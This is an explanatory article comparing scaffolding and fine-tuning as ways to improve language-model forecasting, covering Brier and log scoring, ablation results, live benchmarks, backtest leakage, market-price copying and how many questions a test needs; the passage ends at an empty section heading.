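# Scaffolding and fine-tuning as ways to improve machine judgmental forecasting

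## What are the two ways to improve a machine forecaster?

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by researching and reasoning about each case, when too little data exists for a purely statistical model. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of war breaking out with North Korea. An insurer can count past floods, but this risk has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases.

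Governments and companies have long relied on people for such judgments. Researchers now also use large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can improve these models' forecasts in two ways. They can leave the model unchanged and add software around it, such as a search tool or a procedure that averages several answers. Or they can train the model further on questions whose outcomes are already known.

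### A question, and the people who answer such questions well

In April 2023 a forecasting platform asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the question with its background and resolution criteria. SpaceX had received a launch licence on 14 April and called off a launch on 17 April because of a frozen valve, and Elon Musk had written that the company would try again in a few days. The question would resolve Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. It resolved Yes on 20 April.

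No time series can settle a question like that, so a forecaster might ask how often a company that calls off a launch tries again within two weeks, then adjust for the licence and for Musk's record of optimism. The resolution criteria matter as much as the headline, because a rocket that cleared the pad and then broke up in flight would still have counted. In general, a forecasting question has to specify the event, the date and the rule for deciding whether the event happened, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Once the outcome is known, the question is resolved, and researchers can use it to score or train a forecaster.

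The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, took the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people, and put them into five teams of twelve. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if luck had produced them. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on the ordinary teams. Most of the tournament's volunteers were not professionals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among them.

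### How a forecast earns its score

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Researchers average this over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some papers use an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Mellers and colleagues use it in the 2014 study, so their scores look misleadingly high next to recent ones.

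The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true probability of an event is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the short derivation of the expected score:

$$E[(p - X)^2] = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

Here $X$ is the outcome. The last term depends only on the event, so a forecaster does best by reporting $p = q$, which makes the first term zero. If the true probability is 0.8, a report of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, a report of 0.9 scores 0.17 and a report of 1 scores 0.20. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting the true probability. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus considers a plausible rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the true answer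 of 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, and a false answer of 5% scores 0.80.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, in which higher scores are better. Its baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast earns 0, and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A forecast of 80% earns about +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus also publishes a peer score, which measures how far a forecaster's logarithmic score is above or below the average of the other forecasters' scores on the same question.

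The Brier score and Metaculus's baseline score mostly give good scores to the same forecasters, but the baseline score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a baseline score of −564. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the baseline score falls to −897. A few such mistakes can therefore leave a forecaster with a poor score on Metaculus but a respectable Brier score.

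Any single number also hides what kind of mistake the forecaster makes. Take four events, of which two happened, and two forecasters:

| Event | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | happened | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | did not happen | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | did not happen | 50% | 10% |

Both have a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Forecaster A has perfect calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: A said 50% and half the events happened. But A's list is useless for telling the events apart. Forecaster B has perfect discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and terrible calibration, since everything B put at 30% came true. (Four events are far too few to judge anyone by. Real assessments group hundreds of forecasts.)

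The difference matters for what one can repair. If B's pattern holds, anyone can improve B's next forecasts with arithmetic, by moving the 30s up and the 10s down. No arithmetic will help A, because A's forecasts contain nothing to work with. A standard formula splits the Brier score accordingly:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. To calculate the other two terms, we sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination, often called resolution, is the average squared gap between that frequency and *b*. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and for B it is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25. Mellers and colleagues found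 that superforecasters did better on both calibration and discrimination, and that much of their lead came from discrimination. Work on language models also uses this split. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, reports it for forecasts that Anthropic's Claude Opus made on prediction markets.

### Where the line between scaffold and fine-tuning runs

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and together with the input they determine what the model writes. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, here on forecasting questions. A scaffold is everything built around a model whose weights stay fixed: search, prompts, tools, repeated runs, and the arithmetic that combines or adjusts the answers. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, similarly separates pre-training and fine-tuning, which update a model's parameters, from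 learning that leaves them frozen and collects experience in an external memory.

That second possibility creates some borderline cases, because a scaffold can learn too. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecasting model a memory of its past work. After a batch of questions resolves, the model receives the evidence that came out later and writes a second analysis of each question. The system compares this with the original forecast and turns the differences into general notes, filed by type of question, on which factors mattered, which signals misled and how much confidence the evidence had justified. When a new question arrives, the model reads the notes for that type. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the average Brier score on the Prophet Arena benchmark fell from 0.150 to 0.075 (on the version of the score that sums over all possible answers). The method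 still counts as a scaffold, because notes made with one model also improved the forecasts of a different one, which shows that the learning was not stored in the weights of either model.

The size of that gain should be treated with caution, because it covers only four weeks of questions and the improvement on a second benchmark, FutureX, was smaller, from 0.241 to 0.187. Oddly, GPT-5-mini without the memory, but with access to evidence from after the resolution, scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena, worse than the memory system scored without that evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest hindsight bias and overconfidence as reasons. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a simpler kind of memory, also a scaffold, in which an agent keeps a notebook on a single event and rereads it each time it updates its forecast.

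Recalibration also belongs to the scaffold, though less obviously, because the formula is fitted on outcomes, the same sort of data that one could use for training. In the IARPA tournament, as Mellers and colleagues describe, the winning team averaged its members' forecasts on the log-odds scale and then applied an exponent it had estimated from data. An exponent above 1 moves the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. With an exponent of 2, for example, 70% becomes about 84%. This step adjusted the combined forecast without teaching the forecasters anything or changing their individual answers. Recalibrating a language model's answers likewise leaves the model unchanged.

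Some systems combine the two methods by putting a fine-tuned model inside a scaffold. To learn how much each method contributes, researchers have to test them separately.

### An early system that contained both

Halawi and colleagues built such a system and tested its parts. They collected 5,516 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms and kept 914 for the final test. Those 914 all opened after 1 June 2023, later than anything in the training data of the models they used. The crowd forecast, which combines the probabilities given by the people on each platform, scored 0.149 on these questions. Most of the 14 language models that answered without help did about as well as always forecasting 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208.

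The scaffold begins with retrieval. A model writes search queries, some directly from the question and some from sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries might look for polls, while those from sub-questions might look for news on campaign finance or the economy. News services return articles published before the simulated forecast date. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discards those with low ratings and summarizes the rest. The forecasting model then receives the most relevant summaries (15 in the final configuration).

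In the reasoning step, the system prompts the model to rephrase the question, argue for and against the event, weigh those arguments to reach an initial probability, and check that probability for over- or underconfidence against historical base rates. The system collects six forecasts, three from an unmodified GPT-4 with three different prompts and three from a fine-tuned GPT-4. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers. Halawi and colleagues also tried standard recalibration methods, but these did not help because the combined forecasts were already well calibrated.

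The fine-tuning is the more inventive part. Good written reasoning by human forecasters is scarce, so the team used models to write it. For each training question and simulated date, they generated 16 candidate answers with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, varying the prompts and articles, and kept the answers whose probabilities scored better than the crowd's.

Used alone, that filter would teach the model to be overconfident. If the crowd gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, an answer of 99% would beat the crowd even if it was a lucky guess. The team therefore discarded answers more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's figure and moved the probability in each remaining example halfway towards that figure, so 80% would become 75% in this case. The filters left 13,253 of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, and the team had the budget to train on only the 6,000 most recent. Later work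 also uses outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model directly according to how well its probability scored.

To see what each part contributed, Halawi and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Without fine-tuning and without retrieval | 0.206 |

Retrieval accounted for 0.020 of the improvement and fine-tuning for 0.007. Without either, the system scored almost the same as the best unaided model, so the carefully chosen reasoning prompts helped very little. The full system still trailed the crowd by 0.030.

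Halawi and colleagues call the 0.007 gain from fine-tuning significant. It is probably real, since it is more than twice the standard error of either score (0.003 and 0.002), but they warn that their standard errors are likely too low. The gain also doesn't isolate the effect of training. The newest GPT-4 was not open to fine-tuning, so the team trained an older version, and removing the trained model also made the mix of forecasts less varied. Still, the fine-tuned older GPT-4 scored 0.182 alone, slightly better than the newer one without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which started out much weaker, scored 0.183. The models did learn something useful from training, though part of it may simply have been the crowd's judgment, since half of every training target came from the crowd.

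Every model in this experiment is long superseded, and we can't use its scores to judge how present systems compare with the best humans, which only live competition can settle. The experiment is still useful because it separates three factors behind any reported improvement in machine forecasting: the general model (one that nobody is known to have trained specifically for forecasting), the scaffold and the training. Here the best general model scored 0.208 unaided, the scaffold lowered that by 0.022, and training lowered it by another 0.007.

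The effects of scaffolding and fine-tuning are easy to confuse. A team that fine-tunes this year's model, gives it a new search tool and beats last year's system has shown that the combination works, but may credit the fine-tuning for gains the newer model would have made without it. Researchers can avoid this by changing one thing at a time. For example, *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) holds the model, scaffold, tools, questions and limit on tool calls fixed, and varies only what the agent carries over from one day's forecast to the next.

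The gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning may not be additive, even when each is measured cleanly. Halawi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model no reasoning instructions because training had already taught it to reason without them, so fine-tuning replaced part of the scaffold. They also did not report results for fine-tuning without retrieval, so their 0.007 measures the benefit of fine-tuning only for a model that already has the news.

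## How can we tell whether a forecaster has improved?

A gain as small as the 0.007 that Halawi and colleagues measured can come from better judgment, luck, or information that only one version had. Researchers collect scores in two ways. In a live evaluation, they record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, then wait for the questions to resolve. In a backtest, they use questions that have already resolved and try to keep later information away from the model.

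### Three live benchmarks

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives language models 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public databases. One was whether the Philippines would see more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, whereas a model can do fairly well on dataset questions by extrapolating a series.

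*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two leaderboards. The baseline board tests general models without tools or extra training. The tournament board allows any enhancement, including scaffolds and fine-tuning, and provides the market's forecast on market questions. A system may rank near the top of the tournament board because of a newer base model, a better scaffold, training or the market's forecast, and we can't tell which from its rank.

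ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty because entrants join at different times and so answer different questions. For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. For dataset questions, it uses a regression to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. The published figure is a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always answers 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, though the human forecasts date from 2024.

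The index works for ranking entrants on a given day but not for tracking one forecaster over time. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier. Scores are converted to the index using the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which had risen.

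Metaculus introduced FutureEval in February 2026 to bring together its AI forecasting work, including tournaments for bots. In the spring tournament, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots on the remaining questions and compared them with the professionals on those 99, so that bots picked partly because they were lucky would not carry that luck into the comparison. Metaculus uses peer scores for these contests. It also keeps a leaderboard on which every general model gets the same simple scaffold, with current news and five forecasts per question, so differences in score mostly reflect the models.

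FutureX, on which Chang and colleagues' memory system made its smaller gain, is also a live benchmark. Its software gathers new questions daily and collects the answers after the events. It has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions and mainly scores the answer itself, so its own ranking rewards calibration less than the other two do.

### How later information gets into a backtest

Developers can't wait months for questions to resolve every time they test a new prompt, so most experiments on scaffolding and training use backtests. In a backtest, a researcher in 2026 might try to find out how a system would have answered a question in January 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that information from after the question date can reach the system.

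The choice of question can give the answer away. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is No, because the question could not have resolved Yes before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. Questions that models write afterwards from news stories have a different flaw. They are oddly specific, like one that asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

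It is harder to keep later information out of search results. Publishers update articles without changing the publication date, and the sidebar of an old page may carry today's headlines. Sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from January through September of that year. They got a page, supposedly from 14 January, that highlighted the prize.

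Even a perfect archive of old pages would leak information about the future if a modern search engine ranked them, because later events would affect which pages the model reads. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 prominently returns pages about American politics, an association that dates from the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Similarly, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before the pandemic brings up the city's virology institute.

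Answers can also leak into a test through the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff as a guide for users but don't guarantee it, and later stages of training may add newer text. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, generated responses saying it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues gave November as the cutoff in the prompt, it produced the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

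Models may already know the outcomes of the questions used to test them, and telling them to ignore that knowledge does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.086, compared with 0.064 for the others), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Checking the reasoning for such references therefore reveals little about whether a forecast relied on knowledge of those events.

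The 52% is probably not all leakage, because the questions on either side of a cutoff differ in other ways. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's knowledge is more current just after its cutoff than a year later, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't separate the two effects using scores alone, however many questions they collect. Researchers also need an outside reference, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff or a second model that can't have seen the answers.

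Li and colleagues have some better evidence. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Fresher background knowledge may explain part of DeepSeek's advantage, but the gap is large enough that leakage is hard to dismiss.

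A faint trace of the answer is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of $b$, and leaked information moves it a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth, the score improves by

$$b \cdot w(2 - w)$$

If an event happens, a forecast of 60% made without leaked information scores 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts the score to 0.04, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. The formula also implies that leakage does the most damage on surprising outcomes, where $b$ is large. Those are also the questions that look most impressive to get right.

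Good engineering reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined date filters on search, a language model that screened the results, data tools that stopped at the forecast date, and a block on websites that would reveal the answer. A second model then flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. At that rate, if an agent reads 20 results per question and the leaks are randomly distributed, about a quarter of questions would include at least one leak.

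### The "539" dispute

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that used GPT-4o with a simple scaffold. The model searched for articles, listed reasons for and against the event, and adjusted its first estimate. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions and reported 87.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called the bot superhuman on the grounds that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman.

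Critics first questioned the date filter. The announcement had mentioned a question about whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter searched for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later read the bot's code and conceded that it checked for tags showing when a page had last changed, though these may not be reliable.

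The model's cutoff was also in doubt. Phan and colleagues took it to be October 2023, but Danny Halawi noted that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson's election as Speaker of the House late that month, the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. It also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

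Leakage aside, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the bot beat the crowd only after recalibration, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Recalibration improved the bot's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, compared with the crowd's 0.0952. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and declared the conflict of interest, but the objection holds regardless of who makes it.

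Nobody established how much of the original score came from leakage. Halawi's rerun used different questions, and one commenter wanted an independent check before relying on it. Still, FiveThirtyNine's claim to match the crowd should have held up on later questions, and it did not. The only live evidence from the time points the same way, although it isn't about FiveThirtyNine in particular. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported that ten professional forecasters did significantly better than the best bots in a Metaculus tournament (p = 0.036). Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the episode is now useful only as a lesson in method.

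### Copying the market price

Live evaluation prevents a model from already knowing the outcomes, but it doesn't stop the model from copying other forecasters. GPT-4.5 once led the language models on ForecastBench's market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, but it shows almost nothing about the model's judgment.

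Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, measured how much seeing the market price helps models that can also search. They ran each model with and without the price on resolved Polymarket questions whose market price had been between 10% and 90%. Withholding the price worsened leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times larger than any effect of training in the same experiments. With the price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Showing the price to only one of two systems could therefore change which one scores better.

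Having the market price helps models even more when they can't look anything up. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus reports typical index scores of 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, a difference of roughly 0.13 on the Brier scale.

Dominus also asked how many entrants add anything to the market price in their prompt, which dates from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that anyone who copied that price would score 70.93 on the index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three quarters, scored no higher. This comparison comes without a significance test, and some of the other 69 may have been lucky or looked up a newer price. It is still fairer than the headline result, which is that 442 of 527 entrants scored significantly worse than the price in their prompt and none demonstrably beat it.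 That result actually relies on the market price on the day forecasts are due, which ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty. The later price is better informed, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so it is harder to beat than the price entrants were given.

The claim that nobody beat the price is weaker. Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, and such a correction can easily hide a real but modest advantage. Without the correction, two entrants beat even the later price: a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had already singled them out. That argument is only partly convincing for Cassi, which had attracted attention by scoring well on much the same data.

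A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, tested for this by adding each language model's forecast to a statistical model that already included the price. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds, this improved the fit by about 0.001 on a natural-log scale, and newer language models did no better than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, but that figure comes from 23 people in a single round. Most of the language models had no search tools, so the result is little evidence of what a well-built scaffold could add.

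### How many questions does a test need?

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Someone who gives every coin flip 50% scores 0.25, while someone who gives 5% to a particular face of a twenty-sided die scores 0.0475 on average without having shown any more insight. Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench questions. Researchers can largely remove the effect of difficulty with a paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the researcher analyses the difference between their scores on each one.

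The number of questions needed is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the true gap in Brier score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If $\sigma$ is 0.15 and $d$ is 0.01, the answer is 7.84 × 225, or about 1,760 questions. If the forecasters answered different questions and Murphy's 62% applied to them, each would need about 4,640.

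| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if σ = 0.15 | Questions needed if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 440 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 200 |
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 780 |

The smaller σ might suit two versions of one system that mostly agree, so testing a single change takes far fewer questions than ranking unrelated systems. With σ at 0.15, a test on the 265 questions that Afifi and colleagues used would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.026 or more, and a test on the 177 used for FiveThirtyNine would reliably detect only gaps above 0.03.

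A small test can also make unequal forecasters look equal. FutureSearch criticizes a 2024 study that compared a language-model ensemble with a human crowd on 31 questions. The study treated the two as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who always answered 50%, and therefore scored 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd.

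These figures assume that questions are independent, but many are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in September 2024 answering a list of questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both outcomes, while a reckless one can assume a winner and have about an even chance of an excellent score. A thousand such questions may contain little more information than a few dozen. Repeating the test over separate periods would expose the reckless forecaster.

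### What a fair comparison of scaffold and training holds fixed

Scaffolding and fine-tuning have to be compared on the same base model. The cleanest design tests four versions of that model: unmodified, with scaffolding, with fine-tuning, and with both. Comparing all four shows how much the gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning overlap.

The versions being compared must also have access to the same evidence. Researchers can give every version the same fixed set of articles to test judgment alone, or the same search tools and limits to test research and judgment together. But a model that trains on resolved questions also learns what happened in the world, and Paleka and colleagues warn that some of its improvement may just come from this newer knowledge. Test questions should therefore open after the last training question has resolved, and the untrained version should have access to news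 from the training period.

All versions of a forecaster should answer the same questions, and researchers should decide in advance how to handle missing answers. Murphy found large gains for one model, Kimi K2.5, from a scaffold that kept a running written estimate. But the model submitted answers to only 6.2% of market questions without the scaffold, compared with 82.4% with it, and each missing answer counted as a forecast of 50%. Murphy left the result out because the scaffold had mainly helped the model finish its runs. If researchers recalibrate one version, they should recalibrate them all, using past questions that are not in the test.

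Finally, a fair comparison shows the market price to every version or to none. Hiding it gives a better test of independent research, while showing it is closer to how people would use the system. If the versions see the price, the results should also score the price as a forecast, so that readers can tell how much each version added to it.

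## How much does looking up evidence help?

A language model learns nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff unless someone retrains it or gives it newer text. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In June 2025, traders on a prediction market were betting on whether Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, would come out before the end of the year. On 27 June, Musk announced that it would be released just after 4 July, and the market price jumped to between 95% and 99%. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, had a cutoff of 31 May 2024, so however well it reasoned, it couldn't have reacted to the announcement without seeing it.

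### One-shot and agentic search

Suppose a system had to answer the Grok 4 question on 28 June. If it used one-shot retrieval, as Halawi and colleagues' system does, a model would write all its search queries before seeing any results, perhaps "Grok 4 release date" and "xAI new model". The forecasting model would then have to give its probability from summaries of what those queries found, even if the summaries left out something important.

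In agentic search, the model chooses each query after reading the earlier results. It might find Musk's announcement first, then look up how often his past release dates had slipped. If an article suggested that only some customers would get Grok 4 at first, the model could check whether such a release would count. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent also has to decide which sources to trust and when it has enough evidence to stop, and that this extra freedom doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast.

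### Twelve models with and without research tools

*Forecast-Dojo*, from September 2026, tests research tools on an unusually wide range of models. It replays 1,568 resolved Polymarket events at a series of past dates, using an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. The 230 test events ran between March and May 2026. Twelve models forecast each event as of several dates, first without tools and then with a search engine, full article text and the ability to run code. The search engine hid articles dated after the forecast date.

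The tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. The scores below add up the squared errors for every possible answer, and most events had more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those on yes/no questions. On this scale, giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771, and the market price scores 0.498.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of gap to market closed |
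|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 49% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.758 | 0.654 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 49% |

Across all 12 models, the gain ranged from 0.096 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, with a median of 0.135. Without tools, four of the models did worse than if they had given every answer the same probability. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff was only two weeks before the test period, while gpt-oss-120b had the oldest cutoff, in June 2024. A larger gain for the model with older knowledge would be expected if search mainly fills in missing information, but weak models also have more room to improve. The pattern isn't consistent either, since GPT-5.5 gained more than GPT-5.4 despite having a later cutoff.

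Tools closed a larger share of the gap to the market for the stronger models. The share was 58% to 67% for the five proprietary models and 40% to 49% for the seven open-weight models. All 12 models had the same archive and the same limits on tool use, so access to news can't explain the difference.

These gains are probably larger than search would bring on a typical question, because the researchers used a model to screen out events from the test set when the archive held too little evidence about them. Search will help less with an obscure question that no newspaper has covered.

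Forecasts made with tools also improved as evidence accumulated. Between the first and last thirds of an event's forecast dates, their average score fell from 0.670 to 0.606, while the score without tools stayed near 0.769, so the passing of time alone didn't help. Most of the improvement came when there was more news. From one forecast date to the next, scores improved by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. The market's score improved much more over the same period, from 0.597 to 0.438, though traders may have had information missing from the archive.

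### What agentic search adds

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, shows how much forecasting accuracy depends on the way a system searches. In the full system, ten agents research a question independently and each gives a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. Finally, Platt scaling moves the combined probability away from 50%.

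To isolate the effect of search, the team left out the supervisor's check and the Platt scaling and tested two commercial search providers on questions from ForecastBench. In the one-shot version, the model wrote three queries before seeing any results. In the agentic version, it could search as it liked. The Brier scores were:

| Search method | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
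| One-shot | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Agentic | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

Agentic search beat one-shot search by 0.0034 with either provider, and Provider A beat Provider B by slightly more than that. The total gain of 0.0090 is more convincing than either step, because a test with 498 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 0.006 if the two versions mostly agree (σ = 0.05 in the formula for sample size). Alur and colleagues also say the best version had access to Bridgewater's own news collection, so some of its lead may come from better sources.

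A gain of 0.009 seems small next to the results from Forecast-Dojo, even allowing for the different scales. Part of the reason may be that ForecastBench includes dataset questions, which often take little news to answer. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, agentic search lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.085, a gain of 0.031.

Search improved the model's score almost as much when the model also saw the market price (by 0.028, from 0.103 to 0.075) as when it didn't (by 0.031). Alur and colleagues argue that access to prices greatly reduces the benefit of search, and that this partly explains why earlier studies found no benefit, but these results don't show a large reduction. The price does contain some of the same information, since showing it to the model without search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.103.

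The largest effect comes from a live test in August 2025, in which leakage was impossible. On 64 markets that closed within days, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, compared with 0.1111 for the market price. The version without search did worse than always answering 50%, so it must often have been confident and wrong. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but recent news matters most for markets that are about to close.

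Other experiments found that search improves forecasts, especially when it is agentic. In *Hindcast* (2026), which replays prediction markets, retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), retrieval raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. *FutureSim* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 either a single query or agentic search on the day before each question resolved. Agentic search did better, and the probabilities from the single query scored well below the benchmark's reference forecast.

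### Deciding what to look for

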